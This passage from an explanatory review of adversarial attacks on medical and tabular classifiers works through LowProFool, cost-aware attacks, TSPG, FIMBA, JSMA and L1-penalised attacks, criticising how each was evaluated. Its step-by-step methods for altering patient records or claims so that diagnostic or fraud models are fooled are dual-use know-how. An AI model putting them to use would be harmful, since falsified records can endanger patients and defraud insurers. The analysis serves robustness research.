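The attack changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so only features with a weight of zero stay the same. In the table, DeepFool's change to glucose is 3.9 times its change to BMI for both patients, which fits this formula. A count of 8 from such an attack therefore does not measure m(x), which might be 1 or 2.

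Attacks on this model had success rates of 75% to 78%. He and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the final prediction was wrong, so flipping a prediction that was already wrong counted as a failure. The model was right for 77% of patients before the attack, so we would expect success rates close to these if the attacks flipped nearly every prediction.

### The attack that was meant to be discreet

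Ballet and colleagues introduced LowProFool in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019). Their example was a loan application. An expert who reviews it will look closely at a few features, such as income and age, so the attacker should leave those alone as far as possible and change less important ones. The method gives each feature an importance vᵢ and looks for a flip that minimises

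‖(x′ − x) ⊙ v‖ₚ

where ⊙ means that each change is multiplied by the importance of its feature. In the usual version, the importance is the strength of the correlation between the feature and the outcome. In tests on four datasets, Ballet and colleagues found the changes less perceptible than those of other attacks.

For the two diabetes patients, LowProFool did nearly the opposite of what it was designed to do. It pushed glucose and BMI, the features with the largest weights in the model, to their limits. Such large changes were unnecessary, since C&W flipped both predictions with smaller changes to all six features in the table. The attack's settings may partly explain this. Another problem is that a good diagnostic model relies on many of the same features as a doctor. If the attacker leaves those features alone, changing the others may not shift the score enough.

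Two cases are only an illustration, but the wider benchmark found similar problems in another medical table, a breast-cancer dataset with 569 cases and 30 features that describe cell nuclei. *TabAttackBench* reports that every attack altered more than 80% of these features, whichever model it targeted. Even C&W and DeepFool, which usually stay closer to the data than the other attacks, produced outliers 67% to 93% of the time.

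He and colleagues suggest that all 30 features matter for the diagnosis and that the data may be tightly clustered. Another possible explanation is that some features are geometrically related, such as the radius, perimeter and area of the same nuclei. An attack that changes each of these separately will soon produce measurements that no nucleus could have. As with the diabetes table, far fewer changes may well be enough to flip the prediction.

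### What counts as a small change

One way to redefine "small" is to divide each change by the feature's standard deviation, which measures how much the feature normally varies between patients. A shift of 5 units then counts as large for a feature that rarely moves and as small for one that varies widely. This still treats the features as unrelated. The Mahalanobis distance also takes their correlations into account:

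d(x′, x) = √[(x′ − x) V⁻¹ (x′ − x)ᵀ]

Here V is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how closely each pair moves together. Suppose two features have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, roughly like weight and BMI. Raising both by 1 gives a distance of 1.03. Raising one and lowering the other by 1 gives 4.47, although the straight-line distance is 1.41 in both cases. *TabAttackBench* uses this distance to identify outliers.

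The method needs plenty of data. With 5,000 genes and 500 patients, the covariance matrix estimated directly from the data has no inverse, so the formula doesn't work without further assumptions. The distance also captures only linear relations, so it can miss a broken rule that involves a ratio or a product.

Counting the changed features avoids the problem of units, but a glucose change of 1 then counts the same as a change of 100, and a false laboratory result counts the same as a false questionnaire answer.

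Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that attacks on tabular data shouldn't be defined by how similar the changed input is to the original. In their example, a criminal wants a fraud detector to accept a $200 payment from an Android phone. It isn't clear whether switching to an iPhone is a "perceptible" change, and that may not matter to the criminal, who cares about the price of the switch and the money the payment brings in.

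They therefore replace the distance with a cost c(x, x′), which can be in dollars. Raising a value can cost more than lowering it, and in their attacks the total is the sum of the costs for each changed feature. The attacker also has a gain g from a successful attack, and the difference is the utility:

u = g − c(x, x′)

An attacker who gains g from a record and wants a profit of at least τ can spend up to g − τ on changing it. The permitted size of the change therefore varies between records, whereas most robustness research applies the same limit to every record.

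Suppose a dishonest clinic can get a denied claim approved by altering two diagnosis codes, and each altered code costs it $60 in staff time and expected penalties. The clinic would lose $20 by cheating on a $100 claim but gain $19,880 by cheating on a $20,000 claim. The two claims would count the same on a robustness curve, because both require changing two features.

How hard each feature is to change can also affect which ones an attacker picks. In the earlier linear model with five features, changing glucose can lower the score by 1.1 and changing BMI can lower it by 0.7. For a patient with a score of 0.6, either change is enough. If falsifying glucose requires breaking into a laboratory system, but a nurse types in the BMI, the attacker will choose BMI even though glucose has the larger effect. When there are many features and some are harder to change than others, finding the easiest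 combination that works becomes a knapsack problem, and sorting the features by effect is no longer enough.

Kireev and colleagues use a greedy search that tries every permitted change to a single feature, keeps the one that raises the model's score for the desired class most per dollar, and repeats until the prediction flips. In at least half the cases, the attack it found cost the same as the cheapest possible one, but the average cost was 1.8 times the minimum, and a few attacks cost over 100 times the minimum.

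Kireev and colleagues tested the method on data about card fraud, home loans and automated Twitter accounts. In the card-fraud data, they assumed that a criminal could change the card type, the email domain and the type of device. The average profit per successful attack ranged from about $10 to $125, depending on the model. These amounts depend on their own price estimates, and none of the three datasets is medical. A hospital would have to estimate what it costs an insider to falsify a laboratory value, which is difficult. But Kireev and colleagues point out that a lower bound is enough, because a model that withstands attackers with low costs also withstands those with higher costs.

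### Does the altered record keep its diagnosis?

Counting every f(x′) ≠ y as a successful attack assumes that y, the original record's true class, is also the right answer for the altered record. This is usually safe for images, because changing a few pixels in a scan doesn't remove the tumour from the patient or hide it from a radiologist. In a table, the expert has only the numbers, some of which the attacker has changed, so y may no longer be the right answer for the record the expert sees.

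Changing a single feature in a table can change the correct label. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant whose employment status changes from "employed" to "unemployed". A model that now rejects the application is probably right to do so.

The diabetes cases raise the same problem. LowProFool's version of case 19 describes a 42-year-old with a BMI of 67 and a glucose value just below the diabetes threshold. A doctor who saw only that record would also suspect diabetes. The model's answer is wrong for the real patient, a 24-year-old with a glucose value of 86, but reasonable for the altered record. C&W's version is less clear-cut, because the glucose value is still normal and most of the evidence for diabetes is the BMI of 43.

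Let p(x) be the share of people with record x who have the disease. An ideal model predicts disease when p(x) is above 0.5. If altering a record flips the prediction but p stays on the same side of 0.5, one of the two predictions is wrong. If p also crosses 0.5, the model has responded correctly to different information. In practice, p is hard to estimate even for common records, and it is undefined for a combination of values that no real person has. Without constraints on the alterations, there may be no right answer to compare the prediction with, which is another reason to insist on them.

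Kireev and colleagues deliberately drop the requirement that the altered record keep its true class. They count any change as a threat if it is feasible, affordable and achieves the attacker's goal. That makes sense for security, since an insurer loses the same amount of money whether the false record was subtle or crude. But a high success rate under this definition isn't evidence that the model has learned the disease badly. To show that, a researcher needs a reason to believe the diagnosis should have stayed the same, such as changes no larger than measurement error or a doctor's opinion of the altered record.

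### Turning one tissue into another

In an extreme example, *Cellular State Transformations Using Deep Learning for Precision Medicine Applications* (Targonski, Bender and colleagues, 2020) adapts an image attack to gene-expression profiles from 53 types of human tissue. Its system, the Transcriptome State Perturbation Generator (TSPG), uses a neural network called a generator to propose a change to the activity of every gene. A classifier the researchers had already trained then predicts the tissue type, while another network classifies each profile as altered or real.

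Training rewards the generator for altered profiles that the classifier assigns to the chosen tissue, that pass as real, that keep the total change small and that stay close to a profile drawn at random from the chosen tissue's distribution. With 36 genes, the classifier assigned all the altered profiles to the chosen tissue, a nerve in the leg. With other sets of 107 to 4,386 genes, it assigned between 99.8% and 100% of them to that tissue.

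The altered profiles came to resemble the target tissue, and they clustered with genuine samples of it when Targonski and colleagues plotted them. The researchers also altered one sample from each of the 53 tissues to look like the left ventricle of the heart and listed the 20 genes that rose most in each. The 53 lists contained only 85 different genes, many involved in heart and muscle function. The genes that fell most were more varied, 642 in all, and mostly related to the tissue the sample came from.

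Targonski and colleagues concluded that neural networks for gene-expression data are vulnerable to attack and that tricking theirs was trivial. The second claim is hard to accept as it stands, because if a profile has the gene activity of heart muscle, "heart" is the correct label, and a classifier that still labeled it "brain" would be worse. The success rate of nearly 100% shows that the generator can produce convincing profiles, but not how little a profile would have to change before the classifier made a mistake. The researchers weren't trying to measure that. They wanted biologically meaningful changes, and they expected that a shift between very different tissues might have to be large.

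They also used TSPG to make a profile from a man with stage 3 kidney cancer look like normal kidney tissue. Of 18,368 genes, 862 changed by an unusually large amount, with 418 rising and 444 falling. A standard statistical comparison of 236 tumours with 61 normal samples also picked out 85% of the genes that rose, but only 34% of those that fell. The researchers think many of the remaining changes are specific to this man's tumour. Some could instead be by-products of how the generator works, and only laboratory tests could tell the two apart.

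Suppose a hospital's classifier receives the altered profile and reports normal tissue. The report might be correct if a treatment had really changed the patient's values for those genes, but it would be dangerously wrong if somebody had edited the file, because the tumour would still be there. The numbers are identical in both cases, so no classifier that sees only the profile can tell them apart. Training it to answer "tumour" for the edited file would also make it answer "tumour" for a healthy kidney with the same values.

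## Choosing genes by their importance to the model

TSPG altered every gene in a profile, but an attacker who wants to alter only some must choose which ones. With a linear model, the best method is to rank the genes by how far each can shift the score, but that requires knowing the weights. An attacker who can only submit profiles and see outputs could instead estimate how much each gene contributes to the model's predictions and change those that contribute most.

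*FIMBA* (Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi, 2024) tested this idea on models that detect cancer and COVID-19 from gene activity. The Feature Importance Black-Box Attack (FIMBA) ranks genes by their SHAP values and moves the values of the top k towards those of a sample that the model misclassifies. Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi believed it was the first black-box attack on gene-expression data.

### How SHAP values divide up a prediction

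Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in 2017. It adapts a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for one patient and its average output.

Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in a set S have the patient's values and the other features vary as they do among other patients. With N features, the SHAP value of feature j is

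φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S that does not contain j. The second bracket is the change in output when the patient's value for j is added to what is already known. The first bracket is a weight. If someone revealed the features in a random order, it would be the chance that exactly the features in S came before j. A SHAP value is therefore the average effect of revealing a feature, over all possible orders. (The formula printed in *FIMBA* must contain a misprint, because neither term in its second bracket uses the patient's value for j.)

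The small decision tree from earlier makes a convenient example. It predicts diabetes, coded as 1, if glucose is above 125 or BMI is above 30. Suppose that 20% of patients exceed the glucose threshold and 40% exceed the BMI threshold, independently of each other. The average output is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.52. For a patient with a glucose value of 130 and a BMI of 31, the output is 1, so the two features have 0.48 to share:

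- If glucose comes first, it raises the output from 0.52 to 1, and BMI adds nothing.
- If BMI comes first, it adds the whole 0.48, and glucose adds nothing.

Averaging the two orders gives each feature a SHAP value of 0.24. Both contributed to the diagnosis, but changing only one would not flip it. SHAP values measure how much each feature contributed to a prediction, not which changes would reverse it.

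In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value can also differ from the effect of changing that feature. If the features are independent, the SHAP value is the feature's weight times the patient's value minus the average. For example, if the average glucose value is 100 and the weight is 0.05, glucose has a SHAP value of 0.9 for a patient at 118 and zero for a patient at 100. But lowering glucose by 20 would lower both patients' scores by 1. Averaging the absolute SHAP values over several patients, the usual way to rank features for a whole model, makes an attacker less likely to overlook such a feature.

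The exact formula is impractical for gene-expression data. Twenty features form about a million sets, and each additional feature doubles that number. Software therefore estimates the values from a sample of sets or orders.

### How FIMBA alters a profile

The attacker starts with a collection of samples whose true diagnoses are known. The attack then has four steps:

1. The attacker submits the samples to the model and keeps the ones that it misclassifies.
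2. For each profile they want to alter, the attacker finds the nearest misclassified sample and uses it as the target.
3. The attacker ranks the genes by SHAP value.
4. The attacker moves the top k genes most of the way to the target's values and leaves the rest alone.

The last step uses evenly spaced values between the original value a and the target's value b:

new value = a + i × (b − a) / (n − 1), for i = 0, 1, …, n − 1

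Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi set n to 10 and took the value at position n − 1. Counting from one, this is the ninth of the ten values, which is 8/9 of the way to the target. If a gene has a value of 0.20 and the target has 0.65, the altered value is 0.60.

A misclassified target is meant to make the altered profile look like one of the model's natural errors. For a tumour sample, a suitable target would be a false negative, another tumour that the model classifies as normal tissue. The altered profile should still resemble a tumour. In principle, this avoids the main objection to TSPG, that its altered profiles had arguably become the tissue they imitated.

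However, a good model provides few such targets. A model that is 99% accurate on about 6,200 test samples misclassifies only about 62, and the nearest of these may be from a different type of cancer. Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi also tried correctly classified samples from the opposite class as targets. This worked too, especially against XGBoost, but the objection applies again, because a tumour profile that moves towards a healthy one may stop looking like a tumour.

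SHAP values from ten samples were enough to rank the genes, and ranking them separately for each profile gave no significant improvement over using one ranking for all. An attacker who has that ranking and a list of misclassified samples can alter another profile without querying the model again.

But a shared ranking can also waste some of the k changes, because it ignores how much each gene's value would change. A gene near the top of the list may already have almost the same value in both samples, so changing it has almost no effect.

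### Two datasets and five models

The cancer dataset combines tumours of 33 types and some normal tissue from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), childhood cancers from TARGET, and more normal tissue from the Genotype-Tissue Expression project (GTEx). It has 18,673 samples, of which 10,506 are tumours. Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi reduced the 60,498 measured genes to 2,881, mainly by choosing those that varied most between samples.

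The COVID-19 dataset consists of individual lung cells from autopsies of 19 people with COVID-19 and seven people without it. Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi drew 50,000 of the 116,314 cells at random, 34,233 of them from people with COVID-19. Each cell has values for 2,000 genes. They rescaled every value in both datasets to between −1 and 1 and used about two-thirds of the samples in each for training.

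They trained five models on each dataset. Two were tree ensembles of 100 trees each, a random forest and XGBoost. The other three were neural networks originally developed for images: a convolutional neural network (CNN), a deeper convolutional network called ResNet, and a vision transformer. To use these networks, they arranged the genes in each profile like pixels in a near-square grid, which could be 40 by 50 for 2,000 genes.

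Using convolutional layers on tabular data is common but odd, because they detect patterns among neighbouring inputs and the order of a table's columns is arbitrary. Results from the three networks may therefore not show how a network designed for tables would respond.

### How accuracy falls as more genes change

Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi changed increasing numbers of genes, attacking 1,000 samples at each setting. They found that no single gene was very damaging to the models. Accuracy began to fall much faster once they had changed about 400 genes, although the point differed between datasets.

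| | Cancer data | COVID-19 data |
|---|---|---|
| Genes in each profile | 2,881 | 2,000 |
| Losses steepen after about | 400 genes (14%) | 400 genes (20%) |
| Tree ensembles level off at | 500–600 genes (17–21%) | 800–1,250 genes (40–63%) |
| Neural networks | keep falling | keep falling |

They plotted the accuracy curves but did not list the accuracy at each k, so these figures are a better guide to the shape of the curves than to the exact accuracies.

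The pattern is the opposite of that in the five-feature example, where changing glucose and BMI flipped most of the predictions and later changes flipped few more. In the gene models, the evidence for a diagnosis is apparently spread over many genes. The hypothetical model with 2,000 equal weights of 0.01 behaves the same way. If an attacker can move each gene by one unit and every patient scores between 4 and 5, the first 400 changes flip no predictions and the next 101 flip all of them.

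For many samples, m(x) could be far lower than 400, because FIMBA uses a fixed ranking and moves each gene towards a single target without checking whether another gene or a more extreme value would work better. Some attacks instead search for a single gene that is enough to change the prediction.

The attack is less interesting at large values of k, because the altered profile becomes almost a copy of the target. The important result is therefore how small k is when accuracy falls.

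Thresholds partly explain the plateau for tree ensembles, but not why the attack fails on the remaining samples. Once every gene that the trees use matches the target, the ensemble should give the target's wrong answer. The attack may fail because it moves profiles only 89% of the way to the target. Misclassified samples often lie just past the decision boundary, so a profile that stops short of one may still be on the right side. The other version of the attack succeeds against XGBoost, which fits this explanation because its targets are correctly classified and usually lie further beyond the boundary.

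### What random changes reveal about the ranking

For comparison, Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi chose genes at random and gave them random values between −1 and 1. FIMBA reduced accuracy with fewer genes changed, but random changes were also very damaging above about 400 genes. Tree ensembles resisted FIMBA better than the neural networks did, yet failed badly under random changes. For large values of k, Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi considered random changes more practical if only efficiency mattered.

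This comparison can't show how much the SHAP ranking contributes, because the random version chooses different genes and also gives them much less realistic values. A random value can fall anywhere in a gene's range, including parts where almost no real samples lie. A better control would choose genes at random but move them towards the same targets as FIMBA does. If that worked nearly as well, the attack's success would come mostly from the targets rather than the ranking.

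### Comparison with four other attacks

Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi also ran two white-box attacks on the neural networks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the gradient to find the most harmful direction and moves every feature by the same amount. Auto-PGD is a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. Both attacks could change every gene by up to 0.5, a quarter of its range.

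The two black-box attacks ran on all five models. Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO) estimates the gradient by making small changes to the input and comparing the outputs. The pixel attack, designed to fool image classifiers by changing very few pixels, uses an evolutionary search.

The table also gives a similarity score between the altered and original data, where 1 means a perfect match. Each range covers all the models tested.

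| Attack | Cancer: accuracy after attack | Cancer: similarity | COVID-19: accuracy after attack | COVID-19: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.1–18.6% | 0.851–0.893 | 0.1–0.2% | 0.333–0.428 |
| Auto-PGD | 0.1–12.1% | 0.963–0.986 | 0.1–32.3% | 0.680–0.681 |
| ZOO | 97.3–99.5% | 0.999 | 78.2–99.2% | 0.998 |
| Pixel attack | 98.7–99.4% | 0.999 | 90.2–99.3% | 0.998 |
| FIMBA | plotted only | 0.893–0.907 | plotted only | 0.751–0.992 |
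| Random changes | plotted only | 0.004–0.005 | plotted only | 0.003–0.041 |

The white-box attacks destroyed the accuracy of most of the networks, while ZOO and the pixel attack barely affected most models. Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi conclude that FIMBA outperforms the other black-box attacks. That is probably true of the versions they ran, but the comparison was uneven. An attack that changes several hundred genes should do more damage than one designed to change a handful. The two researchers had also modified some of the other attacks to make them run faster.

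ZOO could be expected to fail against the tree ensembles, because the small changes it tries usually don't cross any of the trees' thresholds. Its failure reflects this limitation and is little evidence that the trees are robust, since FIMBA could still fool them.

The white-box results are more worrying for anyone who runs such a classifier. A network isn't robust if it loses nearly all its accuracy when every gene's value changes by at most a quarter of its range, regardless of how it performs when the attacker can change only 400 genes.

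### Are the altered profiles hard to detect?

To obtain the similarity scores, Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi joined the gene values from all the samples into one long signal, like a sound recording, and used a Fourier transform to find the strength of each frequency. They compared the results for the original and altered data using the structural similarity index (SSIM), a measure designed for comparing images.

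FIMBA's scores were much higher than those for random changes. On the COVID-19 data, it scored 0.844 to 0.992 against the neural networks, higher than both white-box attacks. On the cancer data, Auto-PGD stayed closer to the original data than FIMBA did, scoring at least 0.963.

FIMBA's similarity scores were lowest among false negatives, the cases where the model misses the disease and an attack would be most dangerous. These scores ranged from 0.349 to 0.709 on the cancer data, and the score for the random forest on the COVID-19 data was only 0.095. The scores for the whole dataset are therefore not enough to call the attack undetectable.

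More fundamentally, the measure depends on the order in which the genes are listed. Frequencies are meaningful in a sound recording because the measurements follow one another in time, but shuffling the genes would change the frequencies without changing any patient's data. Joining all the samples together also doesn't show whether one particular profile is suspicious, which is what a hospital needs to know.

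*Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (2024) proposes two more relevant tests, neither of which Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi ran. One uses anomaly detection to check whether an altered row has unusual values. The other checks whether the model's decision about the row still depends on the features that normally matter.

FIMBA might do badly on the first test. At k = 400, an altered profile has 400 genes that nearly match one sample and well over a thousand that still come from another. Each value is plausible alone because it lies between two real values. But many genes rise and fall together, and the attack can change one without changing the others. A program that predicts each gene's value from the other genes might detect the mismatch.

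### What the attacker needs

Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi call their attack black-box because it doesn't use the model's parameters. But the attacker needs samples similar to the training data, and needs their true diagnoses to tell which ones the model misclassifies. Dyrmishi and colleagues would class an attacker with access to the training data as grey-box, which seems more accurate here.

An attacker doesn't need the true diagnoses, because the version with correctly classified targets needs only two samples that the model puts in opposite classes. Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi also suggest that synthetic data could replace real data. They trained a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress samples and reconstruct them, and it could generate 1,000 artificial samples in about 45 seconds. But they trained it on the same two datasets, so the experiment doesn't show that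 an attacker could manage without them. Public data are a more realistic substitute, since both datasets are free to download and a hospital's classifier might well have been trained on one of them.

The attacker also has to query the model many times to estimate the SHAP values. For one sample, revealing 2,881 genes one at a time in a single order takes 2,882 queries and gives only a rough estimate. Repeating this for ten samples takes almost 29,000 queries. Running that many is trivial for somebody with a copy of the software, but a hospital that logs requests to its classifier could easily notice them.

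Changing 400 genes is a lot for an attack that aims to change few features. A person would need a strong reason to enter 400 new values by hand, but malicious software could do it instantly. For an attacker using such software, the number of changed genes matters mainly because it affects the chance of detection.

For COVID-19, a successful attack on one cell's profile wouldn't change a person's diagnosis, because the model classifies each cell separately and the dataset has about 4,500 cells per person. An attacker would have to alter enough of a person's cell profiles to change the overall result.

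### What the models may have learned

Most of the tumour and normal samples in the cancer dataset differ in source as well as diagnosis. GTEx contributed only normal tissue, while nearly all the tumours came from the other two projects. Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi added GTEx because TCGA had too few normal samples, and those it had came from tissue close to tumours and might share some of the tumours' gene activity.

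This was a sensible reason, but the choice gave the models a possible shortcut. Projects differ in how they collect, store and sequence tissue, and these differences can affect the measured activity of many genes. A model could score well by recognising which project a sample came from. Accuracies were still as high as 99.5% after the ZOO attack, which suggests that the task was very easy for the models. This may be because tumours differ from healthy tissue in so many ways, or partly because of the shortcut.

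If the models did learn differences between laboratories, the most important genes in the SHAP ranking would include those that reveal which project a sample came from. FIMBA would then flip predictions by changing that evidence. The attack would still work on these models, but a classifier trained on samples from a single laboratory might respond quite differently. Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi don't report testing the models on tumour and normal samples from TCGA alone, or checking whether the top genes have a known role in cancer. Either check would help to show whether the models learned differences between laboratories.

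The COVID-19 data have a similar weakness. All the cells come from 26 people, and each cell's label depends on the person it came from. If the data were split into training and test sets randomly by cell, as appears to have been the case, nearly all 26 people had cells in both sets. A model could then do well on the test set by recognising individual people, and its test accuracy would be weak evidence of how it would perform on a new patient.

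### Other attacks guided by importance

The idea of attacking the most important features is older than FIMBA. *Feature Importance Guided Attack* (Gressel, Hegde and colleagues, 2021) introduced FIGA, which ranks features using the data alone, for example by how well each one separates the classes, and then moves the top features towards the average values of the class the attacker wants. The attacker needs to know the target model's features and their average values, but doesn't need to query the model. Gressel and colleagues reject the strategy of LowProFool, the attack from *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, which tries to leave important features alone.

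FIGA's average success rate was 94% across four tables of phishing websites and one table of incomes. When Gressel and colleagues built real phishing pages with the required changes, the rate fell to 13.05% according to their abstract, or 52% according to their introduction. Either figure shows that an attack can succeed much less often when the attacker has to produce something that works in the real world instead of just editing a table.

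A 2023 successor, the Minimum Selection Feature Importance Guided Attack (MS-FIGA), needs fewer queries, according to Dyrmishi and colleagues. It groups similar samples and reuses a representative of each group to determine the changes.

*MISLEAD* (Khazanchi, Govindarajulu and colleagues, 2024) also uses SHAP values to choose the direction of each change. The method first works out whether low, medium or high values of a feature favour each class. The attack then moves the features towards the values that favour the desired class, and a binary search finds the smallest limit on the changes that still lets the attack change the prediction. If a limit of 0.5 works, for example, the search tries 0.25, and then a larger or smaller value depending on the result.

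On a bank-marketing dataset with 20 features, limiting each change to one-fifth of the feature's range gave success rates from 58% to 99%, depending on the model. Raising the limit to three-tenths gave rates from 94% to 100%. Khazanchi and colleagues found that changing more than a certain number of features raised the success rate little. Their only other dataset was a table of iris flowers, so the method remains untested on clinical data. The binary search assumes that if one limit succeeds, any larger limit will too. This holds for a linear model if every change helps, but in a more complicated model a larger step could overshoot and restore the original prediction.

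### FIMBA on DNA sequences

Independent researchers have since tested FIMBA on a different kind of data. *GenoArmory* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared four attacks, including FIMBA, on five genomic foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on DNA sequences. The researchers adapted the models to 26 classification tasks, such as recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene. They measured each attack's success as the relative drop in accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 60% would count as 25%.

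| Attack | Average success across five models |
|---|---|
| BertAttack | 99.00% |
| TextFooler | 94.72% |
| PGD | 39.09% |
| FIMBA | 37.10% |

FIMBA came last, even though it was the only one of the four designed for genomic data. BertAttack and TextFooler were originally designed to attack language models by replacing parts of a text. FIMBA's success also varied widely between tasks. Against one model, DNABERT-2, it was 14.9% on one promoter task and 87.1% on a related one.

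Luo and colleagues suspect that limitations in FIMBA's published code and in the original evaluation may explain the weak result. The switch from gene activity to DNA sequences probably matters too. FIMBA moves a gene's activity 89% of the way from one number to another, but a DNA sequence consists of the letters A, C, G and T, which have no values in between. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that FIMBA transfers poorly to DNA sequences, but it doesn't show whether the original results on gene activity would replicate.

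## Following the gradient to a few laboratory values

FIMBA has to query a model thousands of times to estimate which genes matter. A white-box attacker can instead rank one patient's features by calculating the gradient once. For a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights, so it is the same for every patient. In a neural network, it varies between patients and changes as the attacker edits the record.

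*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) uses a tiny network trained to compute "and" to show how a gradient can mislead an attacker about large changes. The network should output 1 only if both inputs round to 1. For the inputs 1 and 0.37 it outputs 0.11, close to the correct answer of 0. For 1 and 0.43 it outputs 0.95, although the second input still rounds to 0. The gradient is very steep between these two points but almost flat when the second input is near 0, where a change of the same size would have little effect.

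Most gradient attacks therefore take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one. In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025), slower attacks succeeded more often. FGSM, which takes only one step, had an average success rate of 33% and ran in 0.055 seconds. Projected gradient descent reached 45% in 0.88 seconds, and AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, reached 65% in 47 seconds.

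However, attacks of this kind tend to change nearly every feature they can. On a tabular dataset with equal numbers of numerical and categorical features, He and colleagues found that FGSM altered 99% of the numerical ones. An attacker who wants to edit only a few laboratory values needs a way to keep the attack from changing the others.

### Changing one or two features at a time

The obvious way to alter only a few features is to change the most influential one, recalculate the gradient and repeat. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which Papernot and colleagues introduced in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, works this way. At each step it calculates how every feature affects the score of every class, ranks the features and changes the top one by a fixed amount. It stops when the prediction flips or the number of changes reaches a limit.

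To rank the features, let a be the rate at which raising a feature increases the score of the class the attacker wants, and let b be the combined rate for all the other classes. The feature's saliency is

S = 0 if a < 0 or b > 0

S = a × |b| otherwise

A feature ranks highly if raising its value increases the score for the desired class and decreases the scores for the others. The same formula with the signs reversed finds features that the attacker should lower.

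The rule can be a poor guide to what works. In this invented example, a model distinguishes three tumour types:

| Gene | Effect on the desired class's score | Effect on each of the other two scores | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | −0.5 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| B | +3 | +0.5 | 0 |
| C | +1 | −1.5 | 1 × 3 = 3 |

Raising any of the three genes by one unit widens the gap between the desired class and the other two by 2.5, so they are equally useful to the attacker. The rule nevertheless ranks gene C first and excludes gene B. This problem disappears if the scores are probabilities, which must add up to 1. Then b is always −a, and the saliency ranks the helpful features in the same order as the gradient.

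The first tests used images of handwritten digits. According to *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a review of attacks and defences, JSMA succeeded 97% of the time and changed 4.02% of the features, or about 32 of the 784 pixels. The review describes JSMA as very slow. JSMA is also greedy, so it doesn't detect when a later change has made an earlier one unnecessary.

### A penalty on every change

Another approach adjusts all the features together but charges the attacker for every change. Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records*, used it to attack a model that predicts whether intensive-care patients will die in hospital. Their attack looks for the altered record x′ that minimises

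max{ s_now(x′) − s_other(x′), −κ } + λ‖x′ − x‖₁

The first term compares the score of the class the model predicts for the original record, s_now, with the score of the class the attacker wants, s_other. The prediction flips when s_now − s_other falls below zero. Attackers can require a wider margin by raising the constant κ, but those who want small changes usually set it to 0.

The second term is λ times the total size of the changes (the L1 norm). With λ at zero, the attack can change every entry without penalty. If λ is too high, the penalty outweighs any gain from changing the record, so the attack leaves it unchanged and fails.

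Sun and colleagues wanted to change few entries because altering many together can make a patient's record show a different illness. For example, if an attack adds both hypertension and heart failure to the record of a patient who had neither, it becomes the record of someone with cardiovascular disease.

They used an L1 penalty, which penalises the total size of the changes, because the number of changed features has no useful gradient. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, had already added the same penalty to the Carlini and Wagner attack on images. The original attack penalises squared changes. The gradient of a squared penalty shrinks as the change gets smaller, so an entry usually ends up slightly altered. The gradient of an L1 penalty is equally strong for a change of any size, so the penalty returns an entry to exactly its original value if changing it helps the attack too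 little.

Minimising the total change still does not always minimise the number of features changed. Suppose a linear score must fall by 1. One feature has a weight of 3 but can move by at most 0.2, and another has a weight of 2 and can move by up to 0.6. Changing only the second feature, by 0.5, is enough. Moving both features by 0.2 also lowers the score by 1, but the total change is 0.4 instead of 0.5, so the L1 penalty favours changing two features even though changing one is enough.

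### One round of soft thresholding

The attack minimises this objective in rounds. For each entry, let d be the change so far and g the gradient of the gap between the two scores. Each round has two steps:

z = d − α × g

new d = sign(z) × max(|z| − τ, 0)

The first step moves the entry in the direction that closes the gap, and the step size α controls how far. The second step, called soft thresholding, shrinks every change by a threshold τ and sets any change no larger than τ to zero. The penalty strength λ determines τ.

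In the invented round below, the model currently predicts survival, α is 0.1 and τ is 0.02. Every measurement is scaled from 0 to 1. PaCO₂ is the pressure of carbon dioxide in arterial blood, and creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys remove.

| Entry | Change so far | Gradient | After the gradient step | After thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaCO₂, hour 48 | 0 | −0.7 | +0.07 | +0.05 |
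| Sodium, hour 48 | −0.06 | +0.5 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| Creatinine, hour 47 | −0.04 | +0.1 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Glucose, hour 30 | +0.01 | −0.05 | +0.015 | 0 |
| Temperature, hour 5 | 0 | +0.1 | −0.01 | 0 |

In this round, the attack starts changing PaCO₂ because its gradient is strong, and the change to sodium grows. The change to creatinine shrinks from 0.04 to 0.03 because the gradient step adds 0.01 and thresholding removes 0.02. Glucose returns to its original value, and temperature remains unchanged. If a squared penalty had instead shrunk each change by a fifth, all five values would differ from the originals.

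Sun and colleagues give the formula as max(a − λ, 0), which would set every decrease to zero. This must be shorthand, because their attack lowers values as well as raising them. Chen and colleagues, whose procedure they follow, give the full version, which handles both increases and decreases, and also keep each value between 0 and 1. Both papers use the penalty's strength as the threshold, whereas the textbook method uses that strength multiplied by the step size. With small steps, this makes the penalty much stronger than the one written in the objective.

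### Changing 27 of 912 entries

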